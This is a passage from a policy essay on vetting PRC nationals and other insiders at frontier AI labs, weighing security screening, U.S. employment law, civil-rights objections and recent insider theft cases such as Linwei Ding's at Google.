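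Khawam and Schnabel want screening decisions to be based on a person's contacts and conduct, and judging conduct is much easier to defend. An employer learns more from an undeclared post at a Chinese university than from a Sunday phone call to family. A careful lab could ask whether a contact works for the state, whether money changes hands and whether the employee disclosed the relationship. But this fairer test is also weaker against coercion, because the police might visit ordinary parents with no government job. A lab has to choose between flagging nearly everyone with family in China and missing most of those whom Beijing could threaten. A lab that tests only people in a few sensitive jobs still faces that choice, though either option does less harm.

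For the handful of people who can move model weights, Khawam and Schnabel turn to Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD-4), the guidelines that officials have used since 2017 to decide who may hold a U.S. security clearance. Its 13 headings include foreign influence, foreign preference, personal finances and the handling of protected information. Officials are supposed to weigh the whole person. When an applicant has relatives abroad, they ask which country the relatives live in, what the relatives do, and how likely the applicant is to face a choice between them and the United States. The coercion argument is about leverage, and these questions are a better way to assess it than a passport check.

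But the guidelines were written for applicants who are citizens. The first heading is allegiance to the United States, which no lab can sensibly demand of a Chinese citizen on a work visa. A lab would therefore have to drop some headings and decide for itself how much the others count. It would also need to replace the safeguards that accompany the guidelines. A defense contractor's employee who is about to lose a clearance normally gets written reasons and can ask for a hearing, but Khawam and Schnabel propose no equivalent for lab staff.

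Their last model is the proposed SL5 Standard for AI Security. The name comes from a 2024 report by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which described five levels of protection for model weights. At the fifth, a lab could withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states. The SL5 Task Force's proposal scales vetting, monitoring and access controls together. That seems right, because a lab that lets any cluster engineer, acting alone, copy the weights depends entirely on its vetting, however thorough, to prevent theft by one of them.

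None of these tests, run once at hiring, addresses the senators' worry about threats that arise later. For the most sensitive roles, Khawam and Schnabel propose continuous vetting, which in government means automated record checks for as long as someone holds the job. These checks can reveal arrests, debts and some foreign travel, but they will not reveal police pressure on an employee's family in China.

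Screening is better suited to detecting bribery than threats. In testimony to a congressional commission on China, Lohn (2026) described the Communist Party as using "carrots" on AI researchers, including recruitment programs such as Thousand Talents, and "sticks," such as Operation Fox Hunt, the campaign to bring fugitives home. A carrot usually involves a contract, a title or a payment, which an investigator has some chance of finding, but threats leave much less evidence.

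The employee who receives a threat is the person most likely to report it, but she has good reason to keep quiet. If she tells the lab, she may lose her access, then her job and her visa with it. A lab could promise that no one will ever lose pay or employment for reporting a threat, even if it moves them away from the weights for a while. Khawam and Schnabel don't discuss such a promise, but it might well do more against coercion than the questionnaire.

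### What employment law allows

A lab that designs its own screening must comply with two federal discrimination laws and a California privacy law. The Immigration and Nationality Act (8 U.S.C. § 1324b) forbids employers to reject or fire citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most green-card holders because of their citizenship status, but it does not give visa holders this protection. The law makes an exception for jobs that legally require citizenship. Export rules do not create such a requirement, because they treat green-card holders and refugees like citizens.

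Employers have often got this wrong. The law firm Clifford Chance paid $132,000 in 2018 after limiting a document-review project to U.S. citizens because it mistakenly believed ITAR required it. General Motors paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle Justice Department findings that, as part of its export checks, it had required green-card holders to show a foreign passport before they could start work. The same year, the department sued SpaceX for turning away refugees and people with asylum, but dropped the case in 2025. The General Motors settlement is the most useful of these for a lab because it concerns the lightest check in the scheme, finding out which workers are foreign persons. A lab has to do this check, and can break the law by asking for the wrong document.

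Since 2025 the Justice Department has put much of its effort into pursuing employers that favor visa holders over Americans. The staffing firm Compunnel agreed in April 2026 to pay $255,420 in penalties and $58,000 in back pay after some of its job ads excluded citizens and green-card holders, according to the department. In August, OpenAI and a subsidiary, Statsig, agreed to pay $3.2 million in a case involving fewer than ten positions, according to the department's *Civil Rights Division Secures Settlement with OpenAI for Discriminating Against U.S. Workers*. Investigators found that OpenAI had left the jobs off its careers website, required paper applications by mail and advertised on the radio late at night. HR Dive reports that both companies denied the allegations.

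The OpenAI case affects the security problem indirectly, though it was not about security. OpenAI was sponsoring foreign workers for green cards, and a researcher who gets a green card is no longer subject to the deemed-export rule. Under the settlement, OpenAI can still sponsor workers, but it must recruit openly for those jobs, and the sponsorship may fail if a qualified American applies.

Faster green cards or faster citizenship would therefore solve much of the labs' legal problem. The wait is long because annual limits by country delay applicants born in China, and a green-card holder normally needs five more years to become a citizen. A new citizen could also apply for a security clearance, which requires a government investigation, if the work required one. But the researcher's parents would still be in Xi'an, so senators who worry about coercion would have little reason to feel safer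 unless the researcher also went through that investigation.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against job discrimination, bans national-origin discrimination in assignments and promotions as well as hiring, so it covers decisions about who may work with weights. The Supreme Court held in 1973 that a citizenship requirement is not in itself national-origin discrimination, but is unlawful if its purpose or effect is to discriminate by national origin. Under Title VII, a lab can therefore more easily defend keeping all visa holders away from the weights than keeping only the Chinese ones away, although the narrower rule would disrupt less work and fit the stated threat better. Even the broad rule carries some risk, since courts have read an older civil rights statute, section 1981, as protecting non-citizens too.

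A test of foreign contacts could also violate Title VII if it disproportionately excludes people of Chinese origin and the lab can't show that the job requires it. The Trump administration told federal agencies in April 2025 to give such cases low priority, but employees can still sue on their own. Limiting the test to a few sensitive jobs, as Khawam and Schnabel suggest, should help a lab defend it. Title VII also has an exception for people who fail a security requirement imposed under a statute or executive order. A private company's own access tiers don't qualify, so a lab can use the exception only if the government imposes the vetting.

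Most frontier labs have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) applies when an employer pays an outside firm to investigate someone. The employer must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing, get written permission, and let the person ask for a copy of the report. Tom Lyons is a former CIA officer who co-founded the 2430 Group, an organization that works against economic espionage. In *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026), he objected that a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate" (quoted in Just Security).

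Lyons has a point, because a spy who reads the report learns what the investigators know and perhaps how they found out. But the right to a copy also lets an honest candidate correct mistakes, which are easy to make here. Thousands of people can share a Chinese name when it is written in the Latin alphabet, so a search that finds "Zhang Wei" on the staff of a military university may have found someone else. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that Congress override the California procedures only for defined sensitive AI roles. Their proposal would be much better if it gave candidates another way to challenge errors.

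A lab can avoid part of the problem by investigating candidates itself, although California still requires employers to give candidates the public records they find unless the candidate waives that right. A 1988 federal law forbids most private employers to use lie detectors on applicants or staff.

### What the labs do now

The labs' closer screening became public in June 2024, when the Financial Times reported that Google and OpenAI had tightened checks on employees and applicants, and that the venture capital firm Sequoia was urging some of its companies to do the same. PYMNTS's *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns*, which summarizes the report, also mentions worries about growing xenophobia in an industry with many skilled workers of Asian ancestry.

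Screening staff did not guarantee good security elsewhere. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) cites five people who say staff had been warning OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The staff argued that controls were lax enough for foreign governments to obtain sensitive information. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. Reuters' sources say OpenAI has begun to change its approach.

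OpenAI's hiring fits that account. In early 2024 it advertised for an insider-risk investigator with at least three years' experience, at $140,000 to $275,000 a year, according to Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. A more recent advertisement asks for at least eight years' experience and offers up to $500,000 before stock. The senior investigator must hold a U.S. security clearance and know the software that collects security logs, detects sensitive data leaving the company and flags employees whose behavior suddenly changes. The clearance requirement in effect limits the job to U.S. citizens, while perhaps half of the research staff they would investigate are not U.S. persons.

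AI labs have also hired more senior people from intelligence and law enforcement. Constantin, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that in August 2025 it made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its head of corporate security. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles that monitor its own staff, and its national security advisory council includes David Cohen, who twice served as deputy director of the CIA. Anthropic told the Financial Times that it uses strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring.

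This evidence doesn't show how closely the labs follow Khawam and Schnabel's model. Most of it is about investigators, who respond when something looks wrong, and very little is about who gets vetted before receiving access to what. "Strict personnel vetting" could mean a careful check of the 20 people who can move model weights or a routine form that everyone fills out. Security teams also may not have the final say, since Huxiu reports that they have no veto.

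Above all, the labs lack information that only governments have. An employer can search court records and LinkedIn, but it can't look up whether an applicant's former supervisor reports to China's Ministry of State Security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued about a week before the June export order, offers a way to get government help. It gave the defense and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency 120 days, until early October, to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to secure the most advanced AI. The partnerships "may include" help with vetting personnel, shared threat intelligence and joint security exercises.

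That wording commits the agencies to very little on vetting, and it doesn't require any lab to accept their help. The clause also doesn't name the FBI, which leads counterintelligence inside the United States, although the memorandum is addressed to its director, among other officials. Because the help is voluntary, it probably would not trigger the security exception in Title VII.

Khawam and Schnabel still see the offer as a way around the California problem. The government would keep the sensitive information and give the lab only a recommendation about a person's access, so the lab would have no counterintelligence report to show anyone. This protects sources well, but a researcher could lose her work because of a file that neither she nor her manager can read. The lab would find it very hard to ignore the recommendation, even if it thought the government had confused her with someone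 of the same name. Defense contractors' employees already have a procedure for contesting such decisions, and the agencies could offer lab staff a similar one along with the vetting.

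## The objection to judging researchers by nationality

Even Khawam and Schnabel's plan would keep a Chinese engineer out of some work because of her nationality. Critics in the third camp think labs and governments should not make decisions on that basis at all. They argue that citizenship and ancestry are very weak evidence of whether someone will betray an employer, and that demanding proof of loyalty harms people even if nothing worse follows.

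Nobody has published good statistics showing that PRC nationals leak secrets even slightly more often than other employees. If a lab had such statistics, it could still be unfair to judge an individual engineer by the group's average.

### The civil-rights argument

Asian Law Caucus' *Trump's New Assault on Chinese Students and Scholars Betrays Americans' Core Values* states the principle most plainly. It was issued in May 2025, just after Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas. The San Francisco legal group objected to targeting people "based on their nationality rather than any individual actions" and asked for notice and a chance to be heard. It compared the policy to the Chinese Exclusion Act of 1882, which kept most Chinese immigrants out of the country for decades.

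That comparison fits the policy's breadth better than its reasoning, since Congress passed the 1882 act largely to protect white workers from competition, and exempted students. The treatment of Japanese Americans in the Second World War is a closer precedent. The general in charge of the West Coast argued that the army could not tell loyal people from disloyal ones in time, and the government forced well over 100,000 people from their homes, most of them U.S. citizens. In 1943 officials gave them a questionnaire that asked them to swear allegiance to the United States and renounce any allegiance to the Japanese emperor. This insulted citizens who had never felt any such allegiance and frightened their immigrant parents, whom American law barred from naturalizing and who might have been left stateless. Nobody proposes anything like this for AI researchers, but the questionnaire shows that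 a loyalty test can do harm however people answer it.

Groups that represent scientists have mostly fought particular bills. In 2025 the Asian American Scholar Forum and three other organizations led a letter from 82 groups against a House spending measure that would in effect have revived the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign that ended in 2022. In October, Asian American Scholar Forum (2025) asked Congress to drop the SAFE Research Act, which would have denied federal science funding to researchers with certain ties to China and other rivals. It argued that the bill would damage American competitiveness as well as the careers of Asian American scholars. Advancing Justice | AAJC, a civil-rights organization, went further and implied that agencies had acted in bad faith, which is much harder to prove than error. It told members of Congress that agencies had profiled and wrongly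 prosecuted scientists of Asian descent "under the pretext of securing American research".

The Asian American Scholar Forum does not oppose research security as such. In *Representative Khanna and CAPAC Chair Meng Deliver Letter* (2026), its director, Gisela Perez Kusakawa, thanked two House Democrats for supporting a National Science Foundation program that helps protect university research. She asked for policies based on data, fairness and due process, and called the choice between security and American values a "false dichotomy". Due process would prevent many mistakes, but security and those values do sometimes conflict. If one person in a thousand would abuse a job, excluding all thousand would add some security, but it would also exclude 999 people who would not have abused it.

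Suspicion can also spread beyond PRC nationals. In November 2026 the journalists' association AAJA (2026) objected to the language of recent espionage coverage involving Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang, an American citizen born in Taiwan. The association accepted that reporting on spying allegations is legitimate, but asked newsrooms to describe people of Chinese and Taiwanese descent carefully.

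Most of this advocacy concerns universities, where researchers expect to publish what they find. Frontier labs have secrets to protect, so arguments for open exchange are weaker there, but the arguments about fairness apply equally to both.

### What a job requires

A Chinese citizen who joins an American lab promises to do the work and keep the company's secrets, not to want the United States to beat China. A French engineer at Apple makes much the same promises, and people don't ask which country she wants to lead the phone industry.

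Scientists have an older version of this argument. In 1942 the sociologist Robert Merton described "universalism" as a norm of science, meaning that scientists should judge a claim by the evidence and ignore the nationality of the person who makes it. Merton also thought that scientists should share their results, which the frontier labs have largely stopped doing. A researcher who agrees to keep discoveries secret can't easily appeal to the openness of science, so the argument from the employment contract is better.

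The objection to judging researchers by nationality is harder to make when a company describes its own work as part of a national contest. Even people who want to help foreign staff talk this way. According to Slashdot, Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI argued in April 2026 for an "accelerated pathway to citizenship" and called foreign hires a "national strategic asset". The policy is generous, but it still rests on what a researcher adds to one country's side, and some researchers do not want to be on a side.

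### Yao Shunyu's resignation

Yao Shunyu, a physicist who studied at Tsinghua and Stanford, joined Anthropic on October 1, 2024, when the company was starting research for its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He resigned on September 19, 2025, and began work at Google DeepMind ten days later.

In *My infant year as an AI researcher*, Yao (2025) wrote that about 40 percent of his decision to leave Anthropic came from strong disagreement with its "anti-china statements", especially a recent announcement that called China an "adversarial nation". He believed most people at the company would disagree with the phrase too, but added, "I don't think there is a way for me to stay." He said the remaining 60 percent was more complicated, and that he could not explain most of it because it involved internal information.

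He also gave a reason outside that split. Anthropic had been his only job in AI, and he did not want one lab to shape everything he knew, particularly now that labs no longer publish their core research. He was otherwise warm about the company and still recommended it as one of the best places for a physicist to start in AI.

Other people's accounts simplified Yao's reasons for leaving. Metz and Tan reported that he left "in part" over the company's view of China, but did not mention that he gave more weight to other reasons. Tech Buzz China's *YAO Shunyu (Stanford physics)* (2026) mentions only the dispute over China. The profile does distinguish him from the Yao Shunyu who works at Tencent. Readers who confuse the two will think he returned to China, when he actually moved from one American lab to another.

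Yao objected to belonging to an organization that called his country an adversary. He did not write that anyone at Anthropic had doubted his loyalty or limited his access. It would be fair to reply that companies are allowed to have opinions on foreign policy, and that an employee who dislikes them can leave, as he did. But leaving is much easier for a researcher whom Google wants to hire than for someone on an H-1B visa, who normally has 60 days after quitting to find another employer or leave the country. An employee in that position is likely to keep quiet instead. Yao's guess about his colleagues may be right, but he offered no evidence for it, and we can't infer from one resignation how many Chinese employees felt as he did.

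### Anthropic's reasons

The announcement that upset Yao was almost certainly Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), which came out 15 days before he resigned. It referred to "adversarial nations like China" and cut off companies with majority Chinese ownership. Anthropic reasoned that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they might use Claude to build tools for the Chinese military. It also said they could improve their own models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, and then compete with American and allied companies. The worry about competition is more commercial than security-related.

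The wording was close to official usage, since U.S. regulations list China as a "foreign adversary" along with Russia, Iran and a few others. Lawyers read the term as a legal category, but an engineer from China may read it as a description of their home country.

The policy restricts access by company ownership rather than citizenship. A Chinese citizen at a Canadian bank can use Claude, but a Canadian who works for a Chinese-owned company in Singapore cannot. Anthropic similarly wrote in a May 2026 essay that it was worried about the Communist Party getting the strongest AI first, and that it did not mean to dismiss Chinese people or China's AI researchers, according to the blog gu-log (2026). It argued that whoever builds the most powerful systems first will have more say over whom AI protects and whom it restricts, and it called for keeping advanced chips from China. Sherwood News' *Anthropic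 really doesn't want the US to help China with AI* counted 16 mentions of "export controls" in the essay.

Anthropic's other complaints have been about Chinese companies. Clark (2025), a written reply to a House committee by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes tests of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 for abilities that matter to national security. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its models on an industrial scale (ChinaTalk, *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*). A competitor can do that through ordinary accounts, without help from anyone on Anthropic's staff.

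People with no loyalty to Beijing also dispute Anthropic's strategy. For example, ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* questions the assumption that if Chinese models come close to American ones, China will also win at putting them to use. A Chinese employee who makes the same point in a meeting is disagreeing about strategy, and a manager who treats it as a warning sign is making the mistake the civil-rights groups describe.

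Part of the September announcement is awkward for Anthropic's Chinese staff. The company argued that Chinese-controlled firms would struggle to resist pressure "regardless of where they operate or of the personal preferences of the individuals" there. The Republican senators make nearly the same argument about individual scientists, although Beijing has less leverage over an engineer in California than over a Chinese company, whose assets it can seize and whose executives it can arrest. Six months later, Emil Michael of the Pentagon used similar logic against Anthropic, citing its PRC employees as a risk and adding to the company's troubles. Anthropic had already lost a Chinese researcher, partly because it was too harsh about China.

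### Pressure from Beijing

The clearest evidence that China's government makes its own demands on these researchers is the border rules that took effect on September 15, 2026. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) quotes the state-run China Daily as saying that officials may bar people from leaving if they are suspected of breaking rules on exports or technology sales and so putting China's "industrial or technological security" at risk. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) describes the target as citizens who engage in illegal activities, which sounds narrower than the China Daily wording, under which suspicion is enough. AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) calls the restrictions "sweeping" and links them to the technology race with the United States. One Beijing resident told the Globe and Mail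 that he had felt no panic until his social media filled up with warnings about the date.

China has restricted exports of some AI technology since 2020, including algorithms that recommend content to users. These rules could affect a PRC national who works as an engineer in San Francisco and flies home for a holiday. If she once built a recommendation system in Beijing, an official could accuse her of having taken it abroad. It is unclear whether anyone will use the rules this way, but it would be sensible for her to consider the risk before traveling.

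Reports of stricter controls come mainly from anonymous sources. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that the travelers would reveal secrets or that Washington would detain them as bargaining chips. Soon afterward The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported travel limits on senior AI staff at companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek. Monitor's *Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v tujino* (2026), a second-hand account in a Slovenian magazine, adds that top AI specialists need Beijing's approval even for short private trips, and that their spouses and children now need it too.

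Several news organizations published these reports over about 18 months, and their accounts are consistent, so some system of travel approval very probably exists. Its reach is much less certain, and the claim about families has the weakest source. The reports are good evidence that Beijing regards AI researchers as a national resource, but they are about people who live and work in China, so they are little evidence of what Beijing asks of Chinese citizens at OpenAI or Google.

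China also tries to attract people back. Reuters reported in 2023, citing government documents and unnamed sources, that a program called Qiming had replaced Thousand Talents and offered recruits signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan (roughly $420,000 to $700,000) and help with buying a home. It focused on fields such as semiconductors. A researcher can turn down such an offer, so it is not coercion. But American investigators treat talent programs as a sign of foreign influence, so even a polite reply to a recruiter could raise suspicion later.

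The best-known case of public criticism of Chinese researchers who stay abroad is from biology. When Yan Ning left Tsinghua for Princeton in 2017, Chinese internet users argued about whether the country had failed her or she had failed the country. Her reception was much friendlier when she returned in 2022. AI researchers abroad may well hear similar criticism from strangers online or from relatives, but there is no good measure of how often they do or how much it affects them.

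### Life between two borders

Metz and Tan report that many Chinese researchers in the United States have trouble getting visas and avoid foreign travel because they fear that American officials will not let them back in. Visa holders from other countries face some of the same problems. In late 2025, Business Insider reported that Google had warned employees on visas of every nationality against traveling abroad because embassies were taking so long to process paperwork.

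Border questioning is more closely tied to ethnicity, at least according to people who have been through it. Asian American Scholar Forum (2023) reported several cases in which officers had questioned Chinese American scientists or their relatives for hours. These were U.S. citizens, so a rule about foreign nationals would not apply to them. Officers can also search phones and laptops at the border without a warrant. They searched the devices of about 47,000 travelers in fiscal year 2024, or roughly one in 9,000. The risk could be far higher for a Chinese AI researcher, but the overall figure doesn't show whether it is.

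*‘China Initiative 2.0’* (Seth, 2026) reports that Robert Fisher, a defense lawyer and former federal prosecutor, described a "large uptick" in federal and state investigations of researchers with links to China. Many of his clients had had their homes searched or been stopped at the border. Fisher also said that most of the investigations had not led to charges, which could mean that investigators are finding nothing or that the cases are new. His impression is a useful warning, but defense lawyers meet people who are already in trouble, so it doesn't measure how much investigations have increased.

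Seth also reports that Wang Danhao, a Chinese semiconductor researcher, died at the University of Michigan in March 2026, shortly after being questioned by federal officers. The timing does not prove that the questioning caused the death, but it would understandably frighten other Chinese scientists.

A PRC national at a San Francisco lab who has never been accused of anything may still wait months for a new visa if she visits her sick father in Wuhan. An American officer may search her phone when she returns, and her employer's screening form may count the trip as a foreign contact. She also has to trust that Chinese officials will let her leave. To avoid all of this, she would have to stay in California and not see him.

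After the arrest of the OpenAI engineer in October 2026, two employees described tense conversations at the company about what the arrest would mean for immigrant workers, according to a Washington Post report quoted by Slashdot. One said that staff had discussed on the company's Slack whether the Trump administration would press OpenAI to stop hiring foreign nationals. Both employees spoke anonymously, and their accounts don't show how widespread the worry was.

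The arrested OpenAI employee was a Saudi national, and the case against him was still unproven. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) reports that prosecutors charged him with trying to intercept conversations, a lesser accusation than spying for a foreign state. OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data. *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) reports that he had lived in the United States for more than a decade and held a green card. Because of the green card, export law would have treated him like a citizen. Yet Attorney General Todd Blanche called the case an alleged theft attempt "by a Saudi national", and colleagues from other countries soon worried about their own jobs, which American-born engineers do not do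 when another American-born engineer steals from an employer.

### If loyalty is beside the point

Defenders of restrictions have a good answer to much of this: coercion works on loyal people too. If the police can reach a researcher's parents, her good character does not protect the lab, and her devotion to them may make her easier to threaten. The new exit rules strengthen this argument because they could let Beijing hold the researcher herself when she visits. Neither the Asian Law Caucus's 2025 statement nor the scholars' forum's 2026 statement addresses the risk of coercion.

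But anyone who relies on the coercion argument has to give up the claim that Chinese researchers are disloyal, because a person who gives way to a threat against her parents is a victim of the Chinese government. The argument also doesn't support the senators' prediction that Chinese nationals "will turn everything they know over to the CCP", or the habit of treating an opinion about export controls as a clue to someone's allegiance, so the objection still fully holds on those points.

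The objection also still has force as a complaint about proportion. If each of the 300 PRC nationals in the imaginary lab has a 1 percent chance of giving way in a given year, a ban on all of them would prevent about three betrayals a year and restrict about 297 people who would have done nothing wrong. If the yearly risk is one in 10,000, the lab would restrict all 300 to prevent one betrayal about every 33 years. Either ban might be worth it to protect something irreplaceable, such as the weights of the company's best model, but would be very hard to justify for ordinary product code.

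The objection fails against a narrow limit on who can do the most dangerous jobs. Judges step aside from cases that involve their relatives without being thought corrupt. The rule is tolerable because it applies to every judge, covers only that case and doesn't reduce the judge's pay or harm their reputation. A lab could treat exposure to coercion similarly. It would ask everyone who can move model weights, including naturalized and American-born staff, whether a foreign government could threaten someone they love, and move those at serious risk to other work at the same pay and rank. A ban on PRC nationals is much harder to justify, because it singles out one group and covers work in which the danger is small.

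Even the fairer rule would mostly affect people with family in China, since few Canadians have parents within reach of a hostile security service. Some excellent engineers would lose work they wanted through no fault of their own. The lab would owe them an honest explanation, and should be able to give it without mentioning loyalty.

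## What the known cases show about insiders

No ruling now in force holds that an employee of an American AI company stole secrets for a foreign government. In January 2026 a jury found that a Google engineer had done so, but the trial judge threw out that finding in August. The other well-known accusations are a criminal case against a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, a lawsuit by xAI against a former engineer, and some unproven claims about an American chief executive. These cases provide little evidence about how much nationality has to do with theft.

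### Linwei Ding and Google

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer working on its supercomputing data centers. From spring 2022 he copied text from internal documents into the notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* puts the total after a year at 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. The documents described the chips and software Google uses to train large models. Prosecutors did not accuse him of taking model weights.

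Ding's job gave him access to the documents. The warning signs were in his conduct. According to the indictment, a Chinese startup offered to make him its chief technology officer within weeks of his first uploads, and in 2023 he founded his own AI company in China while still working for Google. He also had a colleague scan his badge at a Google entrance to make it seem he was at the office while he was in China. Google could have investigated any of this without asking about his citizenship.

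The jury deliberated for three hours before convicting Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Trade secret theft means, roughly, taking a company's secret for someone else's profit while knowing that this will hurt the owner. For economic espionage, prosecutors must also prove that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. Judge Vince Chhabria refused to dismiss the espionage charges in 2025, holding that the foreign government need not have sponsored the theft, Courthouse News reported. The espionage counts therefore depended on what Ding intended or knew when he took the files.

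Those counts failed because Ding uploaded the documents between May 2022 and April 2023, but the evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from the last four months of 2023. Prosecutors argued that he had planned to work with them from the start. They also pointed out that he downloaded the files to his own laptop in December 2023, but Chhabria doubted that they had presented the download to the jury as a theft.

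On August 20 he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts and upheld the seven theft counts. He wrote that nothing at trial had indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, according to the ruling as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). He found that by late 2023 Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

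Ding could have received up to ten years on each theft count. Chhabria sentenced him to one year minus a day and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). Prosecutors may appeal an acquittal of this kind, but in August The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* reported that they had not said whether they would. In October, MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* mentioned an appeal, but it was Ding's own. That month the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026). Sanctions are an administrative decision and do not reinstate the espionage verdict.

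Supporters of a nationality rule can fairly cite Ding, a Chinese citizen who took AI secrets while preparing to build a business in China. A rule against PRC nationals would have denied him access to those secrets, and Beijing can benefit even from entrepreneurs it never recruited. But the case does not support the coercion argument, since nobody has shown that an official threatened him or his family. The Wire China also reports that prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the secrets to anybody.

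Some accounts of the case now look doubtful. In April 2026, between the verdict and the acquittal, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told a House committee that the thefts were "sparked by an encounter with Chinese intelligence officers". *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026) cites the Justice Department's announcement of the verdict for this claim, but the claim is very hard to reconcile with the judge's account of the trial.

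Google had suffered a similar theft years earlier, by an engineer who took nothing to China. Anthony Levandowski, who is French-American, downloaded about 14,000 files from its self-driving car project before leaving in 2016 to found a startup, which Uber bought. He pleaded guilty to one count of trade secret theft and in 2020 received 18 months in prison, a longer sentence than Ding's. President Trump pardoned him before he served it.

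### OpenAI and xAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of hiding a recorder at OpenAI, joined the company in July 2025 after five years at Meta. He worked on its platform for AI agents and has degrees from MIT and Berkeley, according to *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026). A company team that sweeps rooms for bugs found the device on September 30, 2026, two days after someone plugged it into the back of a television.

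According to the Justice Department's summary, the complaint alleges that Alfozan had used a workplace tool to ask about meeting rooms, their calendars and where the executives sat. Someone using a chatbot account in his wife's name had asked how to build a continuous audio recorder and encrypt its memory card. On October 5, cameras filmed him apparently looking behind the television for a device that was no longer there. The FBI arrested him four days later.

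Prosecutors say he had often exchanged messages with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted him for a Saudi AI project. He seemed willing, but intended to stay at OpenAI until his shares vested. The Jerusalem Post's *FBI weighs espionage charges against OpenAI engineer over Saudi ties*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that investigators were examining whether he had gathered information to offer to the Saudi government without being asked. A judge denied him bail. In late October he still faced only the interception charge, which he is fighting. The FBI was considering charges of economic espionage and trade secret theft, but may never bring them. When he was arrested, neither OpenAI nor the FBI had found evidence of a leak.

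A ban on PRC nationals would not have affected Alfozan, a Saudi with a green card. A questionnaire about foreign contacts might have turned up the royal correspondent, if he had answered it honestly. OpenAI found the device through a physical search, which works equally well whoever planted it.

In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, an early engineer on its chatbot Grok, for allegedly copying confidential files to his own storage around the time he sold about $7 million of xAI stock and accepted a job at OpenAI. According to xAI, he admitted in a meeting that he had taken files. The dispute did not involve a foreign country, and no part of xAI's claim depended on his citizenship or immigration status.

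Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred Li from work on generative AI at OpenAI. The order was an emergency measure, not a finding that he stole anything. xAI also sued OpenAI. Lin dismissed that complaint in February 2026, with permission to refile, because xAI had not adequately alleged that OpenAI encouraged the copying or used the files.

If the accusations are true, Ding, Alfozan and Li were all thinking about their next jobs. Ding was preparing to run a company, Alfozan had a job offer from his home country, and Li was leaving for a competitor. Security teams have long treated departing employees as a special risk, and a sudden stock sale or an undeclared company is a better warning sign than an employee's nationality.

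Three cases are also far too few to measure the effect of nationality. Suppose PRC nationals make up 30 percent of technical staff and steal as often as everyone else. The chance that at least one of three accused employees is a PRC national is then 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent, and the chance of at least two is about 22 percent. A list like this one would be unsurprising whether nationality made no difference or a moderate one.

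Cases from neighboring industries show that a rule based on citizenship can easily miss people who steal secrets. Chenguang Gong, an engineer in California, stole files on technology for detecting missile launches and was sentenced to 46 months in prison. The Justice Department describes him as a dual citizen of the United States and China, so a rule that admitted only U.S. citizens would have let him in. Peter Williams, an executive at the defense contractor L3Harris, is from Australia, one of America's closest intelligence partners. He pleaded guilty to two counts of trade secret theft. *US imposes cyber-related sanctions on Russian, UAE individuals and entities* (Arab News, 2026) reports that the Treasury then sanctioned several buyers and sellers of hacking tools, some of them in Russia.

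### The allegations about Nvidia's chief executive

In early November 2026, news organizations reported that a suspected Chinese intelligence operative had targeted Jensen Huang through a personal relationship. Nvidia's board opened an independent investigation and said it had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised company secrets. China denied the espionage claims.

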